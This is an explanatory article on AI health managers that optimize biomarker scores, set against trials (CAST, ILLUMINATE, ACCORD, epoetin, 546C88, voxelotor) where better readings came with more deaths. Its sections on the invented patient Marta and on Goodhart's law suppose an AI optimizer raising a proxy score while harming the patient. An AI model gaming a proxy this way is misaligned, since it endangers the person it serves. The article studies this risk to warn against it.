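# Risks of AI health managers that pursue biomarker targets

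## What is a biomarker target, and why would an AI health manager need one?

An AI health manager is software that uses one person's health data to recommend or carry out changes in diet, behaviour, supplements or drugs. A biomarker is a measured sign of the body's state, such as blood pressure, resting heart rate or the level of LDL cholesterol (the cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein, particles that build up in artery walls). A biomarker target is the value the software aims for, such as LDL cholesterol below 70 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). People usually want a low LDL reading because high LDL makes a heart attack more likely. The software targets the reading because it is available now, while a heart attack may be years away or never happen. Targeting a biomarker has worked well for some biomarkers, including blood pressure. In several other cases, patients whose numbers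 improved died at a higher rate than comparable patients whose numbers did not.

### Biomarkers, outcomes and surrogates

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US government's medical research agency, defines a biomarker as an indicator of normal biology, disease or the response to a treatment. Resting heart rate is one example. The glossary says a biomarker is "not a measure of how an individual feels, functions, or survives". Those are clinical outcomes, which include chest pain, stroke and death. Not everything measurable is a biomarker. The glossary lists walking speed, timed with a stopwatch over 25 feet, among the ways to assess a clinical outcome, because walking is a form of functioning.

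An endpoint is the variable that a study analyses to decide whether a treatment worked. A biomarker used as an endpoint in place of a clinical outcome is called a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure is the classic example. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) points out that lowering it does not immediately make patients feel or function better. But trials had amply shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new blood pressure drug only had to show that the drug lowered blood pressure.

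Few surrogates have that much evidence behind them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a surrogate "validated" when it has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that changing it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data, and a "candidate" is still under evaluation.

Measuring biomarkers is useful. Someone with type 1 diabetes checks blood glucose to set the next insulin dose, and doctors routinely use laboratory values to diagnose illness and follow its course. Problems start when someone infers from an improved value that the treatment helped the patient.

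### How trials measure risk

Testing that inference requires a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in their treatment, so a difference in outcomes is evidence of the treatment's effect.

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a drug and 1,000 to a placebo (a dummy pill) and follows them for five years. In that time, 100 people on the placebo and 80 on the drug have a heart attack. The absolute risk is 10% on the placebo and 8% on the drug, a difference of 2 percentage points, or one heart attack prevented for every 50 people treated. The relative risk is 8% divided by 10%, or 0.80, which advertisers would call a 20% reduction. Relative risk alone can mislead. If only 1% of the placebo group had heart attacks, the same relative risk of 0.80 would mean treating 500 people to prevent one heart attack.

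A hazard ratio compares rates instead of totals. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it, and the hazard ratio is the drug group's hazard divided by the placebo group's. If both hazards stay constant through the five years, the ratio here is ln(0.92)/ln(0.90), or about 0.79. This is close to the relative risk because heart attacks are uncommon in both groups. The two measures differ more when events are common. A hazard ratio above 1 means a higher rate on treatment. For example, a hazard ratio of 1.20 for death means that, at any given moment, treated patients are dying at a rate 20% higher than the comparison group.

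Even with 2,000 people, this invented trial is too small to be conclusive. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of relative risks compatible with the data, runs from 0.60 to 1.06, so it includes 1, which means no effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in risk from 10% to 8%, the researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group for the full five years. A blood pressure trial could be much smaller and shorter. If readings vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 millimetres of mercury, about 140 people per group would give the same chance of detecting a 5-millimetre drop, and the drop would show up quickly. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2020) explains in *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* that heart attacks are rare, whereas every participant has a blood pressure that can change.

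### An invented patient and her health score

Marta is an invented patient. She is 58, wears a wristband that records heart rate, steps and sleep, and has an LDL of 172 mg/dL. Her HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) that has glucose attached to it, is 7.4%. Because red cells live for three to four months, HbA1c reflects average blood glucose over the past two or three months. Marta's is in the diabetic range, since doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% and above.

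Her LDL is high by any current standard. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of the new US cholesterol guideline, supports considering drugs even for young adults whose LDL is 160 mg/dL or more. *Updated guideline recommends earlier intervention to prevent cholesterol disease* (Myshko, 2026) gives the threshold for people with diabetes as under 70 mg/dL.

Marta's AI health manager has one instruction, which is to raise a composite health score out of 100:

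| Component | No points at | Full points at | Marta now |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol (up to 40 points) | 190 mg/dL or more | 70 mg/dL or less | 172 mg/dL, 6 points |
| HbA1c (up to 40 points) | 10% or more | 6% or less | 7.4%, 26 points |
| Resting heart rate (up to 20 points) | 90 beats a minute or more | 60 or less | 72 beats a minute, 12 points |

Points increase linearly between the two limits, so Marta starts at 44. She gains one point for each fall of 3 mg/dL in LDL, 0.1 percentage points in HbA1c or 1.5 beats per minute in heart rate. The score doesn't depend on which drug, diet or supplement caused the fall.

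A score like this is a proxy, a measured quantity that an optimizer is told to improve in place of the real goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the usual reason for using one. The true reward, which expresses what the designer wants from the world, is too complex to write down exactly, so the software optimizes an approximation. Marta's true reward would have to cover how long she lives, how she feels along the way, and how much nausea or inconvenience she would accept for an extra year. Nobody has written that function, and Marta probably could not specify it herself. A surrogate endpoint is also a medical proxy, but researchers traditionally use it to judge a treatment that somebody has already chosen, while Marta's software uses the score to choose the treatment.

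The software is an optimizer because it makes this choice. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The paper contrasts this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The optimizer in that case is the person who designed the cap. Software that predicts Marta's score under a thousand combinations of diet, supplement and dose, then picks the combination with the highest score, is an optimizer by this definition. A fixed rule such as "if LDL is above 70, suggest more fibre" doesn't qualify because it involves no search.

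### The timing problem

A continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin, updates its reading every five minutes, which adds up to 288 readings a day and about 2.1 million in twenty years. Over the same twenty years, Marta may have one heart attack or none. Suppose her risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is 9%, which the 2026 guideline classes as intermediate (5% to under 10%), according to EBSCO, a publisher of medical reference databases. Then 91 of every 100 people like her would get through the decade without an event the software could learn from. If Marta did have one, it would follow thousands of daily decisions, and nothing would show which of them mattered. The damage is also cumulative. The new guideline treats cholesterol as a lifetime exposure, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, so the harm from a poor choice this year might not appear until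 Marta is 80.

This matters most for reinforcement learning, in which software receives a number called a reward after each action and shifts towards the actions that earn more. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method's use outside the laboratory, gives the value of a biomarker as an example of a reward. It also explains that when the real goal is a slow outcome, such as a person's cardiovascular health after six months, the software gets too little feedback after each decision. Designers respond by building a substitute reward from faster outcomes that they believe cause the slow one. Some methods instead combine the fast outcomes with the slow one.

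The same difficulty arises even in intensive care, where the wait for an outcome is under six months and much shorter than Marta's. In *medR* (2026), Xu, Habib and colleagues design rewards for software that learns treatment policies from hospital records. They call clinical outcomes "sparse and delayed". One common design gives a reward of +100 if the patient leaves intensive care alive, −100 if the patient dies there, and nothing before that. The alternative rewards better physiological readings at each step, for example with +1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. They warn that such a rule encourages actions that simply raise blood pressure. Yet their own outcome-based comparison counted only deaths before discharge, on the ground that software should be judged only on what it can control. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, raises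 a similar objection to using deaths within 90 days, which depend partly on things outside medical care, such as a patient's income. If 90 days is too long to wait for a learning signal, twenty years is certainly too long.

Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study software that sees a surrogate after every action but can observe the real outcome in only B out of T rounds. They prove an upper bound on how far the software falls short, in total, of the best decision rule in a given set, and that bound grows with 1 + √(T/B). This factor is 2 when the outcome is observed every round and 11 when it is observed once in a hundred rounds. They also show that in some problems no method can avoid the square-root term, apart from logarithmic factors. Their setting is easier than Marta's because the outcome already exists and can be observed, while nobody can yet observe the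 heart attack she may have at 75.

Marta's manager need not learn everything from Marta. Trials have already established that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, and the software could just apply that result. This seems right for well-tested drugs, but trial results stop helping once the software combines doses, diets and supplements that no outcome trial has tested together, or has to judge whether a particular drug is working in her. The software could also learn from pooled patient data. A company with 100,000 users at Marta's level of risk would see roughly 900 heart attacks and strokes a year, and could learn a good deal from them if it assigned some actions at random and obtained hospital records for years afterwards. Gazi and colleagues describe pooling as a common remedy for scarce data, with the drawback that it pulls decisions towards what suits the average user. Pooling also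 doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes, so the software must still make this week's decisions using the glucose readings it already has.

### The control loop

Whatever the method, the software runs through the same four steps:

1. Measure. The wristband reports heart rate all day, and a blood test every three months gives LDL and HbA1c.
2. Compare with the target. Marta's LDL is 172 mg/dL against a target of 70.
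3. Choose an action, such as a change of diet, a supplement or a higher dose of a drug.
4. Measure again, and use the change in the reading to guide the next choice.

Designers of phone-based health programmes already specify both a long-term goal and a short-term measure. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives the example of a programme for people who want to stop smoking. Its long-term goal, or distal outcome, is seven consecutive days of abstinence by week 12. Its short-term measure, or proximal outcome, is whether the person used a self-control strategy in the past hour. The programme decides every two hours whether to send a prompt, so only the proximal outcome can be measured in time to inform the next decision. Marta's loop has the same structure, but her distal outcome may be decades away.

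How much the loop can do to Marta depends on who carries out the third step. At the lowest degree of control, the software only explains data, such as what her HbA1c of 7.4% means. At the second, it also recommends actions. Athletech News reports that Terra, a virtual coach from InsideTracker, suggests steps for bringing blood metrics back into an "optimal range". *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025) describes a Google research prototype that both explains and recommends, offering insights from wearable and blood data as well as coaching. At the third degree, the software acts with approval. It might prepare a prescription for a higher dose and wait for Marta or her doctor to confirm it. At the fourth, it acts without approval.

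A system that acts without human approval can pose little risk. HeartSteps, a research programme that encourages physical activity, automatically determines whether to send someone a walking suggestion, and the worst likely result is an irritated user. The same degree of control over a drug dose could do much more harm.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a standard example from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.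 Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the effect matters more as more effort goes into optimizing the measure, so they think it is especially important for AI.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. If Marta's manager lowered her resting heart rate from 72 to 60 without changing her risk of a heart attack, that would be the weak form. Some drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack turned out to raise the death rate, which is an example of the strong form.

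## When has improving a biomarker led to more deaths?

Heart rhythm drugs are the best-known example, and researchers have since found similar results for cholesterol, blood glucose, blood pressure and, twice, haemoglobin. In each of these six cases, researchers moved a biomarker in the direction doctors wanted, compared randomly assigned groups, and counted more deaths in the group with the better reading. The increase in deaths is large and clear in some cases but could easily be due to chance in others.

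These six trials were chosen because the treatments failed, so they show that a treatment can improve a biomarker and still increase deaths, but not how often this happens. They may also overstate the size of the harm, because researchers stopped most of them early in response to the results, and stopping a trial when its results look especially bad tends to exaggerate the harm.

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

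A ventricular premature beat is a heartbeat that starts too early, in the heart's lower chambers. Research in the 1980s showed that heart attack survivors who had many of these beats were unusually likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide could eliminate the beats, and doctors reasoned that this would prevent the deaths. Mike Lauer, a senior official at the US National Institutes of Health, recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. Many thought the drugs so obviously worked that a placebo trial would be unethical.

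Doctors also had some evidence from patients. Hospitals tried one drug after another on people with dangerous heart rhythms, and those who responded to a drug lived much longer than those who responded to none. David Rind, who trained in such a hospital, writes in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important* that he asked the cardiologists how they knew the drug was the reason. Perhaps the patients who responded were healthier to begin with and would have outlived the others without it.

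The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) could separate these explanations because it had a run-in, a period before randomisation in which every patient took a drug. The researchers recruited people who had survived a heart attack and who averaged at least six premature beats an hour, with few or no symptoms. They tried the study drugs on each patient, adjusted the dose, and recorded the heartbeat with a portable monitor. Patients entered the main trial only if a drug removed most of their premature beats (80 to 90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine, 2013). The *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) passed this test. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to the active drug or a placebo.

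CAST had excluded patients whose heart rhythm the drug did not improve, so every patient in the comparison, including those on placebo, had already shown the response that doctors wanted. The deaths therefore could not have occurred among patients whose rhythm the drug had never improved, as someone might suspect in an ordinary trial.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths, according to the trial record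 in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

Many accounts of CAST give the death rates from its final analysis as 8.3% on the drugs (63 of 755 patients) and 3.5% on placebo (26 of 743). NEJM Journal Watch reports all of these events as deaths, but Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* labels them as deaths or cardiac arrests, which would include people whom doctors revived. The drugs more than doubled the risk by either definition.

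Rind's suspicion also looks right. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports a one-year death rate of 3.9% in the placebo group, which was low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. Patients who had responded to a drug did well without it, although this may be because people who join trials are often healthier than average.

Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. A doctor following one surviving patient would have seen a steadier heart trace and no new symptoms to warn of the higher risk of death. Software that tries a drug on Marta, confirms that her reading has improved and then keeps her on it would repeat the CAST run-in. Patients who passed that run-in were still more likely to die on the drugs than on placebo.

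### HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) also carries cholesterol in the blood, and people with low HDL cholesterol have more heart disease. The drug torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, including LDL. This raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol, and both changes looked beneficial. *Lessons from Torcetrapib* (Ewart, 2008) describes the inference that torcetrapib should prevent heart disease because it raises HDL.

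*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports on ILLUMINATE, a trial of 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk. Half took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and half took atorvastatin plus torcetrapib. After 12 months on the combination, people's HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. The same percentage fall would take Marta's LDL from 172 to 129 mg/dL and add 14 points to her health score.

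In the torcetrapib trial, the hazard ratio for death was 1.58 (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without. The interval excludes 1, so this is one of the better-supported cases, although Ewart describes the increase as not statistically significant. The researchers ended the trial after a median follow-up of about 18 months.

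With roughly 7,500 people in each group, the risk of death was about 1.1% on torcetrapib and 0.7% without it, or one extra death for about every 240 people treated. In a trial with only 1,000 people in each group, those rates would have meant about 11 deaths against 7, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Imaging would not have revealed the problem either. Medical Xpress reports that parallel studies found no effect on the amount of plaque in the heart's arteries or on the thickness of the artery walls in the neck.

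Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury, an obvious possible cause of the extra deaths. But patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Another possible cause is that the drug raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Barter and colleagues looked back through their data and found a higher risk of death among torcetrapib patients whose potassium had fallen most, but they still describe the mechanism as unknown.

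Evacetrapib, a later drug that blocks the same protein as torcetrapib, did not cause the same harm. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that it improved patients' lipid readings but made no difference to cardiovascular events, which occurred in 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo. The contrast suggests that something particular to torcetrapib killed people, and that the improved cholesterol readings did much less good than doctors had expected.

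### Blood glucose in type 2 diabetes

Marta's score gives full points for an HbA1c of 6%. That is almost exactly the intensive target in ACCORD, a trial of 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. The trial, reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008), randomly assigned patients to an intensive target of below 6.0% or a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9%.

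They had good reasons to expect a benefit. In studies that followed people with diabetes over time, each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths, after adjustment for other risk factors. Some guidelines already recommended near-normal glucose for selected patients, although no sufficiently large trial had tested whether this prevented heart attacks or deaths.

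ACCORD tested a target rather than a particular drug. Doctors chose whatever combination of drugs would bring a patient's number down. They saw patients in the intensive group every month at first and every two months later, and changed their drugs or doses an average of 4.4 times a year, compared with 2.0 times in the standard group. Of the six cases, this one is the most similar to an AI health manager, which would hold a number at a target by repeatedly adjusting several treatments.

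Median HbA1c in the intensive group fell from 8.1% to 6.7% within four months and settled at 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. On Marta's scale, the difference between the groups is worth 11 points. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22). The death rates began to separate after one year. The sponsor ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, on the advice of the trial's safety committee. By then there had been one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively.

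The intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks (3.6% vs. 4.6%) but more deaths from cardiovascular causes (2.6% vs. 1.8%). So a health manager that tracked nonfatal heart attacks instead of HbA1c would still have scored the intensive treatment as a success.

The evidence of harm is much weaker here than in CAST. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 1.01 to 1.46, only just excludes 1. The safety committee also examined the results about every six months, which increased the probability of seeing a difference by chance, and Gerstein and colleagues did not adjust their p-value of 0.04 for these repeated looks.

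Researchers have not settled what caused the extra deaths. One possible cause is hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. Each year, 3.1% of patients in the intensive group and 1.0% in the standard group received medical help for it. The review *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* (2026) still connects the harm in ACCORD to hypoglycaemia. But the committee that classified the deaths, without knowing which treatment each patient had received, judged that only one death in each group was probably related to hypoglycaemia. Gerstein and colleagues also examined weight gain and the use of particular drugs, but found no explanation.

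According to NEJM Journal Watch, a later analysis found that the excess deaths on intensive treatment occurred only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7% during treatment. One serious possibility is that the patients at risk were those whose doctors kept intensifying treatment when their HbA1c would not fall. But randomisation no longer guarantees that the groups being compared are alike, because how far a patient's HbA1c falls depends partly on how ill they are and whether they take their drugs.

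*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* (2023) uses a statistical method, G-estimation, to adjust ACCORD's results for patients who switched treatment. It reports that intensive treatment reduced deaths rather than increased them. This adjustment relies on assumptions about why patients switched, which the original comparison did not need. The reanalysis is a reason to be less confident that intensive treatment caused harm, but it is weak evidence that the treatment saved lives.

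Two other trials did not reproduce ACCORD's excess deaths. In ADVANCE, researchers assigned 11,140 patients to standard treatment or to intensive treatment with an HbA1c target of 6.5% or less, and followed them for a median of five years, according to *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*. The review *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares the results. ADVANCE's intensive group reached 6.4%, the same as ACCORD's, and had 7% fewer deaths than its standard group. In the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT), which had 1,791 patients, the intensive group reached 6.9% and had 6.5% more deaths. Both differences were well within what chance could produce.

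ADVANCE's intensively treated patients reached an HbA1c close to ACCORD's 6.4% with no sign of extra deaths, which suggests that this level is not dangerous in itself. ACCORD's patients started from a median of 8.1%, compared with 7.2% in ADVANCE, so their doctors had to lower it further. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 16.2% of intensively treated patients in ACCORD and only 2.7% in ADVANCE. ACCORD's extra deaths are therefore more likely to have come from how doctors reached the target than from the target itself. VADT fits this explanation less well, since its patients started even higher, at 9.5%, and had more severe hypoglycaemia than ACCORD's without a clear excess of deaths. But the trial was probably too small to detect one.

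### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys make too little of it, so people with kidney disease often become anaemic. Epoetin and darbepoetin are drugs that act like the hormone and reliably raise haemoglobin. Studies had linked higher haemoglobin to longer survival in these patients, so doctors hoped that raising it to normal would help them live longer and feel better.

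Three large trials tested this, but their main results were composite endpoints, which count patients who had any one of several events, such as death, a heart attack or a stroke. A worse composite result does not necessarily mean more deaths.

The Normal Hematocrit Trial, published in 1998, enrolled 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. The researchers aimed for a hematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) of 42% in one group, which is about normal, and 30% in the other. After 29 months, 183 of the 618 patients with the normal target had died, compared with 150 of the 615 with the lower target. A simple calculation from these counts gives a relative risk of death of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). This is borderline evidence that the normal target increased deaths, especially since the trial ended early.

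The 1998 paper did not make this easy to see. *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin* (Coyne, 2012) compares it with the report filed with the FDA, the US drug regulator. The 1998 paper gave a risk ratio of 1.3 for death or heart attack (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.9), but no p-value and no risk ratio for death alone. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) published data cut from the 1998 paper during editing.

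*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the CHOIR trial, which compared haemoglobin targets of 13.5 and 11.3 grams per decilitre in 1,432 patients who were not on dialysis. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the high-target group and 97 in the low-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalised with heart failure. The hazard ratio for this composite outcome was 1.34 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). There were 52 deaths in the high-target group and 36 in the low-target group, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio for death ran from 0.97 to 2.27, so the excess of deaths could be due to chance.

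TREAT was the largest of the three, with 4,038 patients who had diabetes and kidney disease but were not on dialysis. Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009), in *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes*, gave half of them darbepoetin with a haemoglobin target of 13 g/dL. The rest had a placebo, and received darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9. The treated group reached a median of about 12.5 g/dL, compared with 10.6 on placebo. Over a median of 29 months, 412 treated patients and 395 placebo patients died, a hazard ratio of 1.05 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.21). The treated group had nearly twice as many strokes, 101 compared with 53 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68).

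TREAT is strong evidence that aiming for near-normal haemoglobin causes strokes, but no real evidence that it causes deaths. Pooled analyses disagree about deaths. The UK's *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* cites one analysis of eight trials in patients not on dialysis, which found no difference in mortality, and another of six trials, which found 24% more cardiovascular events with higher targets. *Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2012) pooled 24 trials with 10,361 patients and found a statistically significant increase in deaths with higher targets.

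More recent evidence comes from the UK's kidney registry. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (2026) links a haemoglobin target of 12.5 to 14.5 g/dL to a potential increase in deaths over eight months, compared with a target of 9.5 to 11.5. A target of 10.5 to 12.5 showed no such increase. The study was observational, not randomised, but it suggests that moderate correction of anaemia may be safe even if full correction is not.

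### Blood pressure in septic shock

In septic shock, an infection relaxes blood vessels so much that blood pressure collapses and organs run short of oxygen. Nitric oxide, which the body produces in large amounts during severe infection, helps relax the vessels. The experimental drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. In an early trial with 312 patients, doctors using the drug could keep blood pressure at its target with less of the usual pressure-raising drugs. The heart pumped less blood and delivered less oxygen to the tissues, but the researchers saw no serious consequences.

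Lopez and colleagues (2004, *Critical Care Medicine*) then tested whether the drug saved lives. They enrolled 797 patients at 124 intensive care units and adjusted the infusion to keep mean blood pressure between 70 and 90 millimetres of mercury. Xu and colleagues warn about a similar rule, which rewards software whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80.

By day 28, 259 of the 439 patients on the drug (59%) had died, compared with 174 of the 358 on placebo (49%). That is about one extra death for every ten patients treated. Lopez and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. The treated patients had more deaths from cardiovascular causes and fewer from multiple organ failure. They also had more cases of reduced heart output and heart failure, which suggests that the change in the early trial was a warning. Patient Care Online reports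 that tilarginine, which blocks the same enzyme, also failed in patients whose blood pressure had collapsed after a heart attack. Within 30 days, 48% of them had died, compared with 42% on placebo, though that difference could be due to chance.

The harm took only 28 days to appear because about half of the patients would have died in that time anyway. Detecting the harm in ILLUMINATE took 15,067 people and far longer because fewer than 1% of its comparison group died.

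### Haemoglobin in sickle cell disease

The most recent case also involves haemoglobin, but in sickle cell disease, where an inherited form of the protein makes red blood cells stiff and crescent-shaped. The cells break down early, causing anaemia, and block small blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain called vaso-occlusive crises. Voxelotor, which Pfizer sold as Oxbryta, is meant to stop the cells from sickling. If fewer cells sickle and break down, haemoglobin should rise, so a rise seemed a reasonable sign that the drug was treating the disease itself.

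Voxelotor's main trial, HOPE, had 274 patients aged 12 and over. The NHS's *Voxelotor in adolescents and adults with sickle cell disease (HOPE)* reports that haemoglobin rose by 1.0 g/dL after 72 weeks on the full dose and did not change on placebo. According to HCPLive, two patients died in each of the three groups, so the deaths gave no sign of danger.

The FDA approved voxelotor in 2019 for patients aged 12 and over, and in 2021 for children aged 4 to 11. FDA's *Oxbryta (voxelotor) by Pfizer* explains that the agency used accelerated approval. Under this route, the agency can approve a drug based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company generally has to confirm the benefit in later trials.

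A later trial, HOPE Kids 2, enrolled children aged 2 to 14 whose blood flowed unusually fast through the brain's arteries, a sign of higher stroke risk. Most of them lived in Nigeria. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Phase 3, Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study of Voxelotor (GBT440)* (2025) gives results for 120 children on voxelotor and 116 on placebo. Haemoglobin rose by 0.7 g/dL more on voxelotor than on placebo after 24 weeks, and by 1.0 g/dL more after 48 weeks. Blood flow in the brain slowed by 7.8 centimetres a second more on voxelotor than on placebo. Both changes were in the intended direction and statistically significant.

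Yet the children on voxelotor averaged 1.10 crises a year, compared with 0.58 for those on placebo, and 8 of them died, compared with 2 on placebo. The difference in crises is hard to attribute to chance, because the two confidence intervals do not overlap. The difference in deaths is less certain, because ten deaths would split at least this unevenly about one time in ten even if voxelotor had no effect on survival.

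Pfizer's *Plain Language Clinical Study Summary* (2025) notes that the study doctors considered none of the deaths related to voxelotor, yet it lists a sickle cell crisis among the likely causes of six of the eight deaths on the drug. Both can be true because a doctor treating one child sees a known complication of the child's disease and has no particular reason to blame the drug. Only the comparison with the placebo group shows that crises were more frequent on the drug. An AI health manager that monitored a single child would have the same difficulty linking a crisis to the drug.

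Pfizer paused dosing in the trial in May 2024, more than four years after the first approval, and withdrew voxelotor that September. The European Medicines Agency suspended it at the same time. When EMA (2025) confirmed the suspension in October 2025, it also cited a trial in patients with leg ulcers. One patient on voxelotor and none on placebo died in the first 12 weeks. Eight more patients died in the next 12 weeks, but everyone was taking the drug by then, so there is no comparison group for those deaths.

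Early data from two patient registries had suggested that patients had crises more often while taking voxelotor, but the final analysis did not confirm this. The regulator found no clear mechanism for the harm and no group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

### The trials compared

The table counts deaths from any cause only, so it leaves out the strokes in TREAT and the pain crises in HOPE Kids 2.

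| Trial and treatment | Change in the biomarker | Patients compared | Deaths, treated against comparison | Length of follow-up | Is the excess of deaths firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST: encainide or flecainide | Extra heartbeats cut by 80–90% before randomisation | 1,455 | 56 against 22 | 10 months on average | Yes |
| ILLUMINATE: torcetrapib | HDL up 72.1%, LDL down 24.9% | 15,067 | 82 against 51 | About 18 months | Yes |
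| ACCORD: intensive glucose lowering | HbA1c 6.4% against 7.5% | 10,251 | 257 against 203 | 3.5 years on average | Borderline, and absent in ADVANCE and VADT |
| Normal Hematocrit: epoetin | Hematocrit target 42% against 30% | 1,233 | 183 against 150 | 29 months | Borderline |
| CHOIR: epoetin | Haemoglobin target 13.5 against 11.3 g/dL | 1,432 | 52 against 36 | 16 months | No |
| TREAT: darbepoetin | Haemoglobin 12.5 against 10.6 g/dL | 4,038 | 412 against 395 | 29 months | No |
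| Septic shock: 546C88 | Mean blood pressure held at 70–90 with less of other drugs | 797 | 259 against 174, in groups of 439 and 358 | 28 days | Yes |
| HOPE Kids 2: voxelotor | Haemoglobin up 0.7–1.0 g/dL over placebo | 236 | 8 against 2 | Up to about 2 years | No, it rests on ten deaths |

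## How can the number improve while the patient gets worse?

These results are surprising because the treatments improved the biomarker, and people with better readings usually lived longer. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named it in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and defined it strictly as a case in which, on average, the treatment improves the surrogate, improving the surrogate helps patients, and the treatment still harms them.

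Later writers often use a looser definition. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) requires only that a better surrogate value is associated with a better outcome, whether or not the surrogate contributes to that outcome. This definition covers more of the historical cases. Higher HDL cholesterol, for instance, is associated with less heart disease, but trials have given little reason to think that raising it helps.

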